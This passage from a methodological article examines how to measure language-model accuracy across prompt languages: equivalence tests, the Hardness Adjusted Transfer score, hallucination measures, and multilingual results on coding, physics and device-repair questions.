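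When the tester rewords each question separately, accidents of wording tend to cancel out across questions, so two or three versions of each may be enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in model behaviour, resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model, where there is no true difference. A tester can do the same by running the English prompts twice and putting both sets of answers through the full analysis. If a gap appears between the two English runs, there is a fault in the analysis or in how the tester ran the prompts.

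### Showing that language makes no difference

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a model is equally accurate in two languages, since a small test may miss a large gap. In their main experiment, Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro asked ChatGPT 300 common-sense questions in each of five languages, found no significant difference (p = 0.21), and concluded that it was equally accurate in all of them. Their data don't establish this. ChatGPT scored 70.0% in English and 60.6% in Italian, and a simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 17 points. The interval probably overstates the true difference, because English and Italian were the furthest apart of the five languages.

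To claim that language makes no difference, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks that the gap is significantly below the positive margin and significantly above the negative margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between those two limits.

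The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. For prompt languages, a reasonable margin would be the usual difference in results between two English wordings. The margin also has to be fixed before the results are in. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, and warns that such margins can only rule out larger effects, not establish equivalence.

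Equivalence takes many questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number needed when the true difference is zero. If results differ between the languages on 5% of questions and the margin is two points, it gives:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² = 773

The paper describes this as 80% power, but 0.842 gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success. Both must succeed, and the chance of that is only 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the number of questions needed to 1,071. With 250 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the narrowest margin a tester could expect to meet 80% of the time is about 4.1 points.

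For GPT-5 in French on the corrected MGSM, three losses and no gains would be compatible with either no difference or a true loss of about three points.

### Why gaps and transfer scores change with ability

Comparing gaps between models, or between an old model and a new one, can be misleading because the size of a gap depends partly on English accuracy. Suppose two models both keep 80% of their English accuracy when asked in Swahili. If one scores 25% in English and the other scores 75%, their gaps are 5 and 15 points. The better model looks worse at transferring its abilities, although both transfer equally well.

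The transfer score (right in both languages ÷ right in the source language) has the opposite bias. Let S be a question's pass rate in the source language and T its pass rate in the target language. With one attempt in each language, the chance of being right in both is S × T, so:

transfer score = average of (S × T) ÷ average of S

With perfect transfer, T equals S on every question. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of S² is 1/3 and the average of S is 1/2, so the score is 2/3. The score reaches 1 only if the model is completely steady. A model that becomes steadier in every language will therefore seem to transfer better.

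Bajpai and colleagues found both effects in real models. The transfer score on ECLeKTic rose from 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 78% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the relation between source and target pass rates hardly changed.

### The Hardness Adjusted Transfer score

In June 2026, Bajpai and colleagues proposed a measure meant to remove this dependence on ability. A model's average accuracy in the target language depends on two things: how well it does at each level of source pass rate, and how many questions fall at each level. The Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score keeps the first and replaces the second with an even spread:

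HAT = 2 × ∫₀¹ E[T | S = s] ds

E[T | S = s] is the average target pass rate on questions with source pass rate *s*. With perfect transfer it equals *s*, the integral is 1/2, and the factor of 2 brings the score to 1. Few questions fall at some levels, so Bajpai and colleagues rely on the straight line through zero described earlier, T = mS. The integral is then m/2, and the score is simply the slope *m*. They estimate it by least squares:

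m = sum of (s × t) ÷ sum of s²

Suppose three questions have source pass rates of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 and target pass rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The slope is (0.8 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.81.

They calculated the score for 20 models on ECLeKTic, the corrected MGSM and MMLU-ProX-Lite. These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU-ProX-Lite, with English as the source:

| Parameters | Accuracy outside English | Gap (points) | HAT |
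|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14.2% | 2.7 | 0.58 |
| 4 billion | 24.6% | 3.6 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 34.9% | 7.0 | 0.72 |
| 27 billion | 39.4% | 6.4 | 0.77 |

Larger models appear to transfer worse when measured by the gap, far better when measured by accuracy, and gradually better when measured by the HAT score. On ECLeKTic, accuracy in the target languages more than quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest, while the HAT score rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and did not improve beyond 12 billion parameters. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that transfer improves slowly with size.

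To measure progress over time, they divided the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025. They also tried a second grouping, in which a search could move newer models into the older group if that made two straight lines fit the results better. These are the median HAT scores on data held back from the search:

| Test | By date: older, newer | After regrouping: older, newer |
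|---|---|---|
| MGSM, corrected | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.92, 0.98 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 0.73, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.89 |
| ECLeKTic | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.68, 0.69 |

They conclude from these figures that transfer is nearly solved on the first two tests and that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled. The second conclusion depends on the regrouping, since the plain division by date shows a ten-point rise on ECLeKTic. That rise isn't clear evidence of progress, because the older group contains only open models, while the newer one includes Gemini and Claude. A comparison within one family is fairer. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, HAT rose from 0.64 to 0.69 on ECLeKTic and from 0.77 to 0.85 on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

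"Nearly solved" also applies only to the best recent models. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.99, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.89. Newer models may have been trained on the test questions, which would raise their scores without improving transfer.

### Problems with the straight line

The line through zero assumes that if a model always fails a question in English, it never solves that question in another language. But a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. MMLU-ProX-Lite has questions with ten options, so a model that always guessed at random would have a pass rate of about 0.1 in every language. With ten attempts per question, its HAT score would be about 0.53. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.58 on this test with an English accuracy of 16.9%, so this result is poor evidence that small models transfer well. Its score of 0.48 on MGSM is more informative because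 guessing rarely works on that test.

The line also fits badly when a test is too easy. Most of the models solve nearly every MGSM problem in English, so their English pass rates vary too little between questions to fit a line well. For at least a quarter of the models, the line predicted MGSM pass rates less well than the average would have. When Bajpai and colleagues let the line start above or below zero, the ranking of models barely changed on the other two tests (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.97) but changed considerably on MGSM (0.65).

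Finally, the score doesn't completely escape the bias of the transfer score. With one attempt per question, *s* is either 0 or 1, so *s²* equals *s*, and the least-squares formula becomes the transfer score. More attempts reduce the bias gradually. With perfect transfer, evenly spread pass rates and N attempts, the expected slope is about:

1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 2N)

That is 0.67 for one attempt, 0.95 for ten and 0.98 for twenty. A HAT score of 0.95 from ten attempts could therefore mean perfect transfer in a model that is often unsteady. For Gemma 3 4B on MGSM, the score rose as expected, from 0.81 with five attempts to 0.84 with twenty, but it did not rise steadily on the other tests.

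HAT is useful for comparing how well different models transfer, but its intervals are often wide, and it needs about ten times as many model calls as a single-attempt test. Someone choosing a model for Swahili speakers needs to know how accurate it is in Swahili. For comparing languages within one model, ordinary accuracy and the paired gap are enough.

### Errors per answer and errors per word

Long answers also require a choice between measuring errors per answer and per word, because the two measures can rank languages differently. Suppose a model makes one error per 100 words in English and writes 200 words, and makes 1.25 errors per 100 words in Swahili but writes only 80. English answers then contain two errors on average and Swahili answers one. If errors occur at random, about 86% of the English answers and 63% of the Swahili ones contain at least one error, so the model looks more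 reliable in Swahili when measured per answer, even though it makes more errors per word.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) studied hallucinations, statements that are invented or contradict the facts, in 30 languages. Eleven open models answered about 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles, and another model marked the hallucinated tokens. Answers were longer in languages with more training text, so they contained more hallucinated tokens. But the share of hallucinated tokens did not correlate with how much text a language has online.

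That share depends on a correction for the detector's mistakes:

estimated rate = (precision ÷ recall) × share of tokens marked

Precision is the proportion of marked tokens that were hallucinated, and recall is the proportion of hallucinated tokens that the detector marked. Hebrew had the highest estimated hallucination rate, 16.8%, and Sindhi the lowest, 5.8%. Before correction for precision and recall, the rates were roughly 6.7% and 4.9%. The detector's recall was only 33% in Hebrew, so the correction multiplied the Hebrew rate by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. Most of the difference between the two languages therefore comes from the correction, which relies on errors that GPT-4 had inserted into test passages. If the detector finds real Hebrew errors more easily than inserted ones, the Hebrew estimate is too high.

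*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) counted answers with at least one hallucination in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Rates were higher in languages with less text, up to 60% for a very small Qwen model in Icelandic. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, languages, detectors and measures. If Icelandic answers are also shorter, as the first study would suggest, counting by answer understates how much worse they are per word.

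A tester can report both measures along with the average answer length. Neither measure shows whether a short answer left out something the user needed. For technical questions, the tester can list the facts a complete answer must contain, then count how many of them each answer includes and how many false statements it adds.

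## What studies of technical tasks show

Programming is convenient for comparing prompt languages because the technical names can stay fixed while the prose changes, and automatic tests can check the program without a judge reading the reply. HumanEval-XL (2024) compared 23 natural languages this way across 12 programming languages, using GPT-3.5 and smaller models.

### The same programs requested in five languages

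*Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, July 2026) compares code generation from prompts in different languages. It uses CoderEval, a test of 230 Python and 230 Java tasks built from functions in real open-source projects. GPT-4 translated the task descriptions into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Native speakers who research software engineering then corrected the translations, for example where GPT-4 had translated a term that programmers leave in English. Each function's signature, which gives its name and inputs, stayed in English because the automatic tests depend on it.

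Three models from 2024 attempted every task ten times at temperature zero. They also took ClassEval, a harder test that requires writing 100 Python classes, each of which passes only if all its functions work. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Test and model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GPT-4o mini | 23.4 | 30.0 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
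| Python, DeepSeek-V3 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.1 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| Java, GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| Java, DeepSeek-V3 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Java, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1 | 32.3 | 17.9 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| ClassEval, GPT-4o mini | 37.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| ClassEval, DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
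| ClassEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 8.3 |

English comes first in only one of the nine rows. Chinese leads for all three models on the Python tasks, but not on the Java tasks. On ClassEval, it leads only for DeepSeek.

Many of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, although Afrin and colleagues report some of them as statistically significant. They applied McNemar's test to all 2,300 attempts in each language, treating ten attempts at one task as ten separate tasks. By this test, DeepSeek's loss of 0.9 points in Hindi on the Python tasks is significant. The published effect size implies that about 63 attempts changed for the worse and 42 for the better. If the ten attempts at a task mostly agree, as is likely at temperature zero, these changes amount to about six tasks that got worse and four that got better, which gives p = 0.75.

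Most of the Chinese advantage remains under the same rough conversion. GPT-4o mini gained about 21 Python tasks and lost 6 (p = 0.006), Claude gained 20 and lost 7 (p = 0.02), and DeepSeek gained 13 and lost 6 (p = 0.17).

The source of the advantage is less clear. Afrin and colleagues mention the growing amount of Chinese writing about Python, but outsiders can't check this explanation because the developers have not disclosed the training data. The Chinese descriptions may also be clearer than the English originals, which programmers wrote for colleagues who could see the rest of the project. The translator had to work out what each original meant. Wording can matter a lot. Afrin and colleagues cite earlier work on GitHub Copilot that found a 28% difference in correctness between equivalent descriptions of the same code. Translating the Chinese descriptions back into English and running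 them again would test whether clearer wording explains the advantage. If the new English prompts did as well as the Chinese ones, the advantage would come from the wording rather than the language.

The only very large loss was Claude's on Java tasks described in Hindi, where its result fell from 37.1% with English descriptions to 17.9%. The share of its Java programs that compiled also fell, from 49.0% to 33.9%. Claude did as well on Python tasks described in Hindi as on those described in English, so a general difficulty in reading Hindi probably doesn't explain the loss. Something went wrong in how it wrote Java after a Hindi prompt, and identifying the fault would require examining the code that failed to compile.

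### Different programs for one request

The prompt language sometimes changed the model's method as well as its score. One Python task asks for all the classes that inherit from a given class, directly or through others. When the prompt was in Chinese, the model collected them in a set, which drops duplicates. With the English prompt it used a list, so a class that inherits by two routes appeared twice and the program failed its tests.

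In another task, the program has to check whether a folder is valid, and the English and Chinese prompts led to different readings of the request. The program from the English prompt checked that the required files and directories existed. The program from the Chinese prompt checked the files but not the directories, and also checked that one file contained certain fields.

Afrin and colleagues think that such choices explain much of the difference in pass rates, and that prompt language systematically affects them. A handful of examples can't establish that, because two English wordings of one task might also produce one program that uses a set and another that uses a list. A tester could check by having someone sort the programs by method without seeing the prompts, then comparing how often the method changes between English and Chinese with how often it changes between two English paraphrases.

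### Physics questions in 35 languages

Much larger differences appear in physics. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 54 concept inventories. Teachers use these multiple-choice tests, which usually require little calculation, to check whether students understand ideas such as force. The model received screenshots of the questions with English instructions and answered each one three times.

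On the Force Concept Inventory, the most widely translated test, scores ranged from 20% in Punjabi to 74% in Portuguese. The Tamil score was 22%, and guessing among the test's five options would give 20%. Scores were highest in English on 27 of the 36 inventories available in English and at least one other language.

A language's rank also depended on the test. On a quantum mechanics survey, scores were 78% in Japanese and 86% in English. On a test of force and motion, they were 39% in Japanese, 72% in English, and 81% in Spanish. A poor translation of one test could explain such uneven results for one language, and Kortemeyer and colleagues could not assess the quality of most of the translations.

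Using screenshots may also have caused errors. To answer in Punjabi, the model first had to recognise Punjabi letters in a picture, which is a different skill from understanding typed Punjabi. The instructions told the model to write out each question before answering it, so comparing the transcriptions in its replies with the original questions would show how many errors began with misread letters.

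Kortemeyer and colleagues also checked whether the model found the same questions hard in every language, which few studies do. They sorted the questions by how many of the three English attempts were right:

| English attempts right | Correct in other languages |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 18% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 2 of 3 | 48% |
| 3 of 3 | 82% |

The four percentages are far apart. They would be about the same if a question's difficulty in English were unrelated to its difficulty in other languages, so much of what makes a question hard is shared across the languages.

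That shared difficulty could come from interpreting images rather than from physics. GPT-4o answered 81% of text-only questions correctly, but only 49% of those that required it to interpret a drawing or graph. The drawings are essentially the same in every language, so a model that can't interpret one will fail the question in every language. Repeating the table with only text-only questions would remove images as a possible explanation.

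### Repair advice in English and Bangla

People who ask for technical advice usually get several sentences of explanation, which are harder to score than code or a multiple-choice answer. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, collected 991 questions from Reddit about broken phones, broken computers and lost data. Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote reference answers. The researchers translated the questions into Bangla by hand and had six models answer in the language of the question.

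GPT-5.4 mini judged each reply. It gave 1 to 5 points each for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked the advice as safe or unsafe. These are the average correctness scores for the 335 phone questions, calculated from the published scores for each type of fault:

| Model | English | Bangla | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.95 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
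| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.95 | 2.70 | 0.25 |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.69 | 2.39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.64 | 2.44 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.33 | 1.96 | 0.37 |

All six models did worse in Bangla. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the drop is larger for weaker models. The completeness scores fit that conclusion, but the best model had the largest drop in correctness.

The study can't show whether the models misread the questions, because the replies were in Bangla too. A model may understand a question about a charging port but lack the Bangla vocabulary to explain the repair. The judge may also have been harsher or less accurate in Bangla, and no technicians scored a sample of replies to check. Asking for English replies to the Bangla questions would separate reading Bangla from writing it, and let the judge work in English throughout.

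Averaging can also hide a gap in the overall scores. Rahman and colleagues report minimal differences between the languages for Qwen 3.6, but their overall score divides the three five-point ratings by five and averages them with safety. Qwen's loss of 0.27 points for correctness on phone questions therefore lowers the overall score by only about 0.014 (0.27 ÷ 5 ÷ 4).

Safety scores differed less consistently between the languages. On phone repair, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 gave safe advice less than a quarter of the time in either language, so there was little room for the Bangla scores to be lower. On computer repair, GPT-5.4's share of safe replies fell from 88% to 76% in Bangla, which means its share of unsafe replies doubled.

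### Changing the wording within English

Experiments in one language can show how much wording matters without any translation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, rewrote engineering problems in three ways and gave all the versions to 16 models. One version changed the wording, the numbers or both. Another added the formulas and constants that the solution needs. The last reduced the problem to mathematics. The table gives average accuracy:

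| Version | One-step problems | Several-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Rephrased or renumbered | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Facts added | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics only | 89.4% | 79.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning prose into mathematics, not the calculation. The last row supports that, but it doesn't show that the models misread the prose. In one original problem, a platform 2 metres wide sinks 0.01 metres under 60 kilograms, and the model must find the platform's length, given the density of water. The mathematical version is "Let x = 60 / (2 * 0.01 * 1000). Find the result." This removes the prose, but it also removes the need to know that a floating object displaces its own weight of water and to choose which numbers to divide. A version that kept the story and added the equation would show how much the prose matters by itself.

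The drop in the rephrased version is also hard to interpret. The program that wrote it could change the numbers, and its instructions were to make the answer as difficult as possible. A five-point drop may therefore reflect harder arithmetic, or the model may have memorised an answer that was correct only for the original numbers.

The average does not show how much the models differed. On the multi-step problems, the small Qwen2.5-7B scored about 48.7% on the originals, 37.3% after rephrasing, 53.9% with facts added and 69.4% on the mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score changed by no more than 2.5 points at any of these stages.

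Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) changed the prose more directly in *From Canonical to Complex*. They worsened the clarity, spelling or technical terms of 33 thermodynamics questions and ran each version ten times with GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 52% on the original questions.

| What became worse | Moderately | Severely |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 40% | 43% |
| Spelling and punctuation | 52% | 41% |
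| Technical terms | 53% | 49% |

Moderately bad spelling had no effect, and neither did replacing technical terms with loose equivalents. The formulas stayed in place, so the model could probably work out from ΔU = 0 and ΔH = 0 what "gas behavior" meant.

Unclear prose lowered scores the most, but part of that loss may come from missing content. In the example that Geißler and colleagues print, the original question has "an ideal gas" where the unclear version has a "gas process". Without "ideal", the question lacks a necessary condition. The sample is also small, so a fall of 12 points means four of 33 questions.

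Poorly written prompts from real users usually have more than one kind of flaw. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied English written as a foreign language. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at four levels of fluency. One request at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". They gave 5,000 such prompts to 34 open models, and a judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

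When a prompt scored one point higher on one aspect of fluency, measured on a four-point scale, the reply was rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, replies from a model ten times larger were rated about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely repeated users' spelling and grammar mistakes.

One of those aspects, content, covers how relevant and developed the ideas are, so a prompt with a low content score may give the model less information. In pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies. All the tasks were writing tasks, such as emails and stories, where a clumsy request may lead to a simple reply. The correct answer to a technical question doesn't depend on the user's style, so the effect could be smaller there. It could also be larger if a mistake in the prompt obscures a condition of the question.

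### What equal error rates can prove

People often draw a conclusion about the inside of a model from results like these. If it makes as many errors in French as in English, they reason, it must be relying on its internal knowledge of the field and not on the wording. For that to follow, all of these have to be true:

1. The model is equally accurate in both languages, and not only on the questions tested.
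2. The model needs the prose to answer the questions.
3. A model that relied on the wording would make more errors in one of the languages.
4. Whatever doesn't depend on the wording comes from knowledge of the field.

Small tests often can't establish that a model is equally accurate in two languages. On ClassEval, Afrin and colleagues found no significant difference between languages for DeepSeek or GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek passed 41 of 100 classes in English and 36 in Spanish. The published effect size implies that it passed 9 classes only in English and 4 only in Spanish, so the 95% interval for switching to Spanish runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 12. An equivalence test with enough questions would show whether any difference is small enough to ignore.

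Scores near the top or bottom of the scale can also hide a difference. CoderEval's functions often depend on other code in their project, which Afrin and colleagues did not supply. If 60% of the tasks were impossible without that code, a 10-point gap on the remaining 40% would shrink to 4 points overall. Easy questions can hide a difference too, because a model that only partly understands them may still get them right.

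A tester can check for both by deliberately damaging the prose, such as by deleting a condition from each question. If the score hardly falls, the test could not have detected a misreading of the French prompts either.

To check whether a model needs the prose description, a tester can run each task with only the function signature, and again with a meaningless function name. One function in the programming study has the English name "directlyProvidedBy", and a model that has seen the project's code may need only that name. If the model still passes most of the tests without a description, equal pass rates across languages don't show how well it reads descriptions.

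The weakest of the four assumptions is that a model relying on wording would make more errors in one language than in the other. Such a model may read French and English equally well. A better test is to change the wording so that the correct answer changes. In the syrup problem, changing "15 mg per kilogram" to "15 mg in total" changes the answer from 11.25 mL to 0.625 mL. A model that follows the wording will switch to the new answer in both languages, while one that repeats a familiar solution will still give 11.25 mL.

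Finally, a model that answers a question correctly both before and after translation may not be relying on knowledge of the field. The syrup problem, for example, mainly tests arithmetic. Asking each question with and without the necessary facts, as described earlier, separates recall from the other skills the question tests.

### The same questions or only the same number

Two equal scores can also conceal many differences that cancel out. Both of these invented models answer 225 of 250 questions correctly in each language:

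| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both languages | 22 | 5 |
| Wrong only in English | 3 | 20 |
| Wrong only in French | 3 | 20 |

The prompt's language hardly matters for model A, but it changes model B's result on 40 of the 250 questions. With a 10% failure rate in each language, about 2.5 questions (250 × 0.1 × 0.1) would fail in both languages if the failures were unrelated, and model B is close to that number.

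Model B may still read both languages well but give inconsistent answers. The tester can check by running the English questions a second time. If about 40 results change between the two English runs, switching to French has added no further changes. If only 6 change, the language matters a great deal, even though the English and French scores are the same.

Failing the same questions in every language, as model A does, doesn't prove a lack of knowledge either. If a question is ambiguous, like the MGSM quilt question, a careful translation keeps the ambiguity, and a model that chooses the answer missing from the key is marked wrong in every language. A wrong answer key, a drawing that the model can't interpret or a missing piece of code would also cause failures in every language.

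The wrong answers help to tell these apart. When GPT-4o failed a physics question all three times, it chose the same wrong option each time in 53% of cases. Random choice among four wrong options would do that about 6% of the time. The tester should then check whether the model chooses that option in other languages too. A wrong answer that recurs in every language may reflect a misconception or a reasonable reading of a faulty question. People who know the subject should solve the question without seeing the answer key, and the tester should also test a clearer wording.

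If all these checks succeed, the tester can say that the model reads the two languages about equally well on questions of this kind, and that most of its errors come from something the versions share. This conclusion is much narrower than the claim that wording doesn't matter.

### What unequal error rates can prove

A lower score in French shows that the model misreads French only if the difference in accuracy is real, the prompts in both languages mean the same thing, and the scoring is equally accurate for both. Misreading must also be the only way that changing the language could have caused errors.

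The programming results show why this is too quick. GPT-4o mini passed 30.0% of Python attempts with Chinese prompts and 23.4% with English ones. By the same reasoning, it misreads English, which is very unlikely for a model trained largely on English text. Each of these rival explanations has its own check:

| Why the scores could differ | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | DeepSeek's 0.9-point loss in Hindi | Count tasks, not attempts |
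| One version is clearer | Chinese descriptions of Python tasks | Translate them back and rerun them in English |
| The model memorised the English test | Well-known questions with published answers | Write new questions or change the numbers |
| The model can't make out the letters | Screenshots in Punjabi | Compare its transcription with the original |
| The reply is at fault | Java code that doesn't compile | Score form separately from content |
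| The judge is less accurate in one language | Repair advice in Bangla | Have speakers mark a sample |
| The model can't recall a fact | A drug named without its dose | Supply the fact in the prompt |
| The answers are unsteady | A right answer on six attempts in ten | Repeat each prompt |

Comparing failures question by question can also help identify translation errors. If a model gets a question wrong only in French, the translation may be faulty, but if it gets the question wrong in French, Hindi and Swahili and right only in English, three separate translation errors are less likely. The English version may contain a clue that the translators removed, or the training data may have included the English question and its answer.

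Wrong answers can provide direct evidence of misreading. Before running the test, the tester can work out what answer each likely misreading would produce. In the syrup problem, overlooking "per kilogram" gives 0.625 mL, while reading "120 mg in every 5 mL" as 120 mg in every millilitre gives 2.25 mL. A misplaced decimal point gives 1.125 mL, which suggests an arithmetic error instead. If the French errors cluster at 0.625 mL and the English ones don't, and restating the question in English removes the French errors, misreading is the likely cause. Errors scattered over many values would suggest another cause.
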